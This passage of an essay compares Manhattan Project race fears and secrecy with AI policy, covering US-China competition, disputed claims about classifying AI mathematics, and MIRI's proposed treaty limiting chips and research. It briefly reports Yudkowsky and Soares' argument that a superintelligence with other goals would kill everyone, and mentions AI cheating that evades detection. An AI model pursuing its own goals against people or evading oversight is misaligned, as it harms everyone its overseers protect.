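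Other officials changed their minds gradually. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". By June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November the Alsos mission reached Strasbourg, where Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had been a professor. HistoryNet describes how Samuel Goudsmit read the captured papers, which included correspondence with Heisenberg. He concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. Groves does not seem to have been fully convinced until the Allies captured the German scientists and their materials the following spring.

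### Why only Rotblat left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, was the only scientist who left the project when the German threat disappeared. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he published in 1985, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, since thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany. He also reasoned that since the Americans were taking so long, the Germans could not be about to finish first. Late that year, when it became clear that Germany had abandoned its project, he asked to go home.

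When Rotblat decided to leave Los Alamos, security officers there accused him, in a thick file, of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that much of the file was invented. The head of intelligence conceded that it was worthless but still ordered him not to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official explanation was that Rotblat was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. Ellsberg writes that officials also threatened to deport him, but Rotblat doesn't mention this threat in his own account.

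The order supports Belfield's point about secrecy, although secrecy does not explain why everyone else stayed. Anyone at Los Alamos could see how long the work was taking and that Germany was losing the war. The reason Rotblat heard most often from colleagues was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought that these people were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. Sharing Goudsmit's findings might therefore have changed few minds.

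### How far the argument holds

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable when the race began. According to the New York Review of Books, German chemists had discovered fission and the Allies had evidence of German interest in heavy water. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says many people believed Germany might have a two-year lead. Even the Bulletin article says American scientists were "surely right" to support a crash programme in 1942, given how little they knew. Belfield's remaining criticism is that the programme did not change when better information arrived in 1943 and 1944.

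Better information might not have stopped the project even then. By the summer of 1943 the army was building factories, and American officials had backed the project because they thought a bomb could be decisive in a long war, whoever else had one. It is therefore doubtful that Britain could have ended it that summer by insisting that there would be no German bomb, as the Federation of American Scientists suggests. Groves's remark at dinner suggests that he already had another opponent in mind.

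A more general objection is that Belfield chose his two main cases because the fear in them turned out to be false, so they cannot show how often people are wrong about races. To measure that, a historian would have to count every time a government feared a rival's programme, rightly or wrongly, and every time a government overlooked a real one. Belfield has accepted this, and says he meant to offer a cautionary example and did not claim to have found a general tendency.

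Governments have also underestimated their rivals. The German army did so in 1942, and Bernstein and Cassidy, who have studied the Farm Hall recordings, describe the German scientists' shock when the news of Hiroshima made them realise they were far behind. American officials then made a similar mistake. They expected the Soviet Union to take about a decade to build a bomb, but it tested one in 1949.

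Openness does not always correct a mistaken fear, either. In 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would end its biological weapons programme, and it did. Soviet leaders suspected that the Americans would cheat, and in the 1970s, partly for that reason, they built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

### Is there an AI race with China?

Belfield thought a mistaken AI race would most likely begin with American fear of a Chinese project. The 2022 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article played down the danger of an "AI gap". It noted that the United States and its allies dominated the most influential research and the supply of advanced chips, and that more than 85 per cent of Chinese doctoral students in America stayed there.

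That reassurance is now partly out of date, because Chinese and American companies are competing. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which nearly matched the best reasoning model OpenAI then offered the public. By July 2026, the Trump administration was trying to balance competition against cybersecurity as increasingly capable Chinese models appeared, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026).

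The Chinese government's published plans suggest that its priority is spreading the use of AI, though they don't settle whether it also has a crash programme to build AI that surpasses people. The "AI Plus" policy that China's State Council issued in August 2025 is mostly about using AI in industry, science and public services, and it aims for AI devices and agents to reach a usage rate above 70 per cent by 2027. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that he wanted to develop superintelligence. But Alibaba had promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years, while Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in a single year.

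Belfield estimated that an AI programme as large as the Manhattan Project relative to the economy would cost about $84 billion a year. One American company spent nearly that much in a year without a government project. On spending alone, a Chinese official in 2025 had more reason to believe in an American crash programme than an American official had to believe in a Chinese one.

American AI policy has not been consistent with an all-out race like the one against Germany in 1942, when nobody in Washington would have argued for selling uranium to the Germans to keep them dependent on American supplies. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*, but in December President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology.

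None of this rules out a secret Chinese project, which would be as hard to disprove as the German one was for Groves. Belfield suggests watching for large purchases of chips, unusual government spending and leading researchers who stop publishing. Georgy Flerov inferred the existence of the American bomb project in 1942 because leading researchers had stopped publishing. Researchers can download and test many Chinese models, which makes it harder to bluff about them than about missiles, but a company or government can still exaggerate what an unreleased model can do. The Bulletin article cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a rival might waste a lot of money trying to match a faked capability.

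Compton's memo is a reason to ask who gains from talk of a race. In an interview reported by Fortune (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen said that when he discussed AI with someone in Washington, the talk was about the government's wish to damage technology companies, but that it went "very differently" with the same person if he mentioned China. Dean Ball, who worked on the AI Action Plan before he joined OpenAI, has predicted that the administration will make it legally risky to use Chinese models, which compete with OpenAI's. Both men's interests are good reasons to look for independent evidence, though they don't show that either man is wrong.

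### Did officials threaten to classify AI?

The best-known story about secrecy in AI also comes from Andreessen, who told it to the journalist Bari Weiss in a late 2024 interview, The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. He and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, had gone to Washington to argue against strict regulation. He said officials in the Biden administration told them that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War, that those areas had stopped advancing, and that it could do the same to the mathematics behind AI.

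Horowitz gives a milder version in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (AWG, 2026). He says he told an official that regulating AI models amounted to outlawing mathematics. The official replied that the government could do that because it had done so "in the '40s around nuclear physics", and that some of the material was still classified. In Horowitz's account, the official claimed a legal power but did not announce a plan or say that whole branches of physics had stopped.

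Neither account identifies the speaker, and no official is known to have confirmed the remark. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes the two investors as saying in July 2024 that they had met Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, among others, but that does not show that either official made the remark. Weiss later raised Andreessen's account with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in an interview covered by Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. According to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen's description of AI meetings with Biden administration*, Altman had been in meetings with the administration and denied hearing of any plan to restrict AI to a few companies. His denial concerned a different part of Andreessen's story, so it neither confirms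 nor refutes the remark about physics.

Both investors had a stake in the story. Andreessen gave at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump, and The Free Press disclosed that he had been one of its early investors. But the two versions agree on the main point, and the "born secret" rule of 1946 largely supports what the official in Horowitz's version said about the law.

Physics continued under the secrecy law, despite the claim that it stopped. The United States kept weapons design and enrichment secret, and controlled fusion research until 1958, but most of physics stayed open. The Atomic Energy Commission paid for large accelerators whose results appeared in journals. Horowitz suspects that classification might explain why fundamental physics has advanced so little since Einstein's time, but he admits that he does not know what was classified. Physicists working in the open discovered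 quarks and the Higgs boson after the law took effect.

David Sacks revived Andreessen's story in March 2026, according to the conservative campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2026). At the time, the Trump administration was trying to punish Anthropic for its contract terms. In June, the administration issued an executive order calling for a procedure through which laboratories could voluntarily submit models for government review before release, as Schwartz and Palazzolo report. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* notes that Trump's officials had mocked the idea when it came from Biden.

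### What secrecy buys and what it costs

In a 2024 argument over whether companies should publish their models, the investor Vinod Khosla asked Marc Andreessen, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" (Confino 2024, *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*). The question assumes that the Manhattan Project's secrecy worked, which it did against Germany. Restricted Data's *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) reproduces the first reactions at Farm Hall, where Weizsäcker doubted that the Hiroshima bomb had anything to do with uranium. Allied secrecy may also have made it easier for the German army to drop its own project in 1942, and so helped prevent a race on the German side.

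Horowitz argues that classification achieved nothing, because Soviet spies obtained the bomb's design anyway. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that the spies saved the Soviet Union about two years. If so, perfect secrecy would have delayed the Soviet bomb from 1949 to about 1951, which is a real gain but much smaller than a lasting monopoly.

Secrecy about AI methods has delayed rivals less. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later, DeepSeek matched much of o1's performance and published its own method. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, hiding a method gives little protection when customers anywhere can query the model. As with the bomb, the most useful information for a rival may have been that such a model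 could be built.

Some of the harm from secrecy falls on the people who impose it, as the near-accident at Oak Ridge showed. Truthout's *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* argues that the bomb would have taken longer if Groves had fully enforced compartmentalisation. AI laboratories need outside criticism at least as much as the bomb project did, because nobody has a settled theory of how their models behave. Independent researchers find many faults just by using released models.

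The government's own checks can be hidden too. In August 2026 the White House told companies that it would not publish its framework for reviewing models. Semafor reported industry concern that firms outside the briefing would not join a scheme they knew little about. Adam Thierer, an analyst at R Street, called the scheme "de facto licensing". A month earlier, Altman said OpenAI had made changes during talks with officials before going ahead with a release, but he did not say what they were (Smillie 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Outside experts therefore cannot judge whether the government asked for the right changes.

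A compromise that allowed safety research to be published but kept methods for making models more powerful secret would be difficult, because the same work often serves both purposes. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour, partly because they wanted AI to do what people intend. A censor at the time would probably have passed the paper as safety research, but the technique later turned language models into useful commercial assistants.

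### Proposals to ban AI research

Some people want to stop the research itself. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth. They lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation in Berkeley that has studied the problem for two decades. They argue that because modern AI systems are trained rather than designed line by line, developers cannot choose a system's ultimate goals, and a superintelligence with other goals would have no reason to keep people alive. They call for an international treaty to supervise all large collections of AI chips, with a suggested threshold as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. They would also make it illegal to publish research on more efficient and powerful AI techniques. Under their proposal,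 states would have to be prepared to destroy a rogue data centre by force.

MIRI's technical governance team turned this into a draft agreement in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The agreement would also prohibit research that advanced towards superintelligence or made cheating harder to detect.

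An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that in training, so 16 of them perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵. At that rate, an unregistered cluster would take 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴. Exceeding the upper limit of 10²⁴ in a few months would require hundreds of chips, or many small clusters working together.

But researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued for five years after the treaty began, a training run at the legal limit could match one that would have needed about 180 times (2^7.5) as much computing at the start. This is why MIRI's team wants to restrict research as well as chips.

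That is also the hardest part to enforce, as the American attempt to contain cryptography showed. Experience in biology is a little more encouraging. In 1974 American biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain genetic engineering experiments until they had agreed on safety rules, and most complied. In January 2012 influenza researchers stopped work on making the H5N1 bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. They planned to pause for 60 days but continued the pause for a year. In both cases the experiments were easy to specify, few laboratories could do them, and the scientists expected to resume. AI research has far more participants, and Yudkowsky and Soares want it to stop for much longer.

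Much of the disagreement depends on how likely disaster is. Losing a generation of AI research would be a small loss by comparison if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence. Otherwise, the treaty would give governments power over a whole science and its equipment to prevent something that was never going to happen. Belfield's advice also applies here. An American government would be unlikely to stop if it believed that China was continuing in secret, so the treaty would depend on whether inspectors could find the chips.

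### Are chips like uranium?

Advanced chips probably come from fewer sources than uranium does. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, manufactures most of the world's best AI chips, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. A government that controlled both could limit how many chips anyone received. The comparison with uranium is weaker once the chips leave the factory.

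| | Nuclear explosive | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Enrichment plants or reactors in several countries | A handful of factories that depend on one supplier of machines |
| Amount needed | Set mainly by physics | Falls as methods improve |
| Detection | Radiation, and large specialised plants | Electricity use and heat, much like any data centre |
| Civilian uses | Few | Many |
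| Copying the result | Every bomb needs new material | A trained model can be copied like any other file |

Smuggling shows how hard the chips are to track. In December 2025 the American Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had illegally exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Chips are also harder to inspect than plutonium, which inspectors can weigh and compare with a reactor's records, because a chip looks the same whether it is training a dangerous model or recommending films.

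DeepSeek's published figures for V3, the model on which it built R1, show that a training run can exceed MIRI's proposed limit without using a conspicuous amount of electricity. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips in just under two months. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each active parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than three times the limit. A cluster of that size needs roughly three megawatts of electricity, which would not stand out from an ordinary factory's use. The largest American training centres use hundreds of times as much.

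The finished model has 671 billion parameters in total, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A single server with eight H200 chips has enough memory to hold them. DeepSeek put the file online for anyone to download, and later controls on chips cannot retrieve the copies people made.

Chip controls could therefore stop someone from secretly training a frontier model, at least for now, because training one requires a very large and visible site. They are much weaker against a group that waits a few years, reads the published methods and repeats the work with fewer chips. Uranium has remained a bottleneck for eighty years because a bomb needs some minimum amount of fissile material, however good the published designs are. Chip controls would need a lower threshold every few years, and would eventually cover equipment that universities and small companies own.
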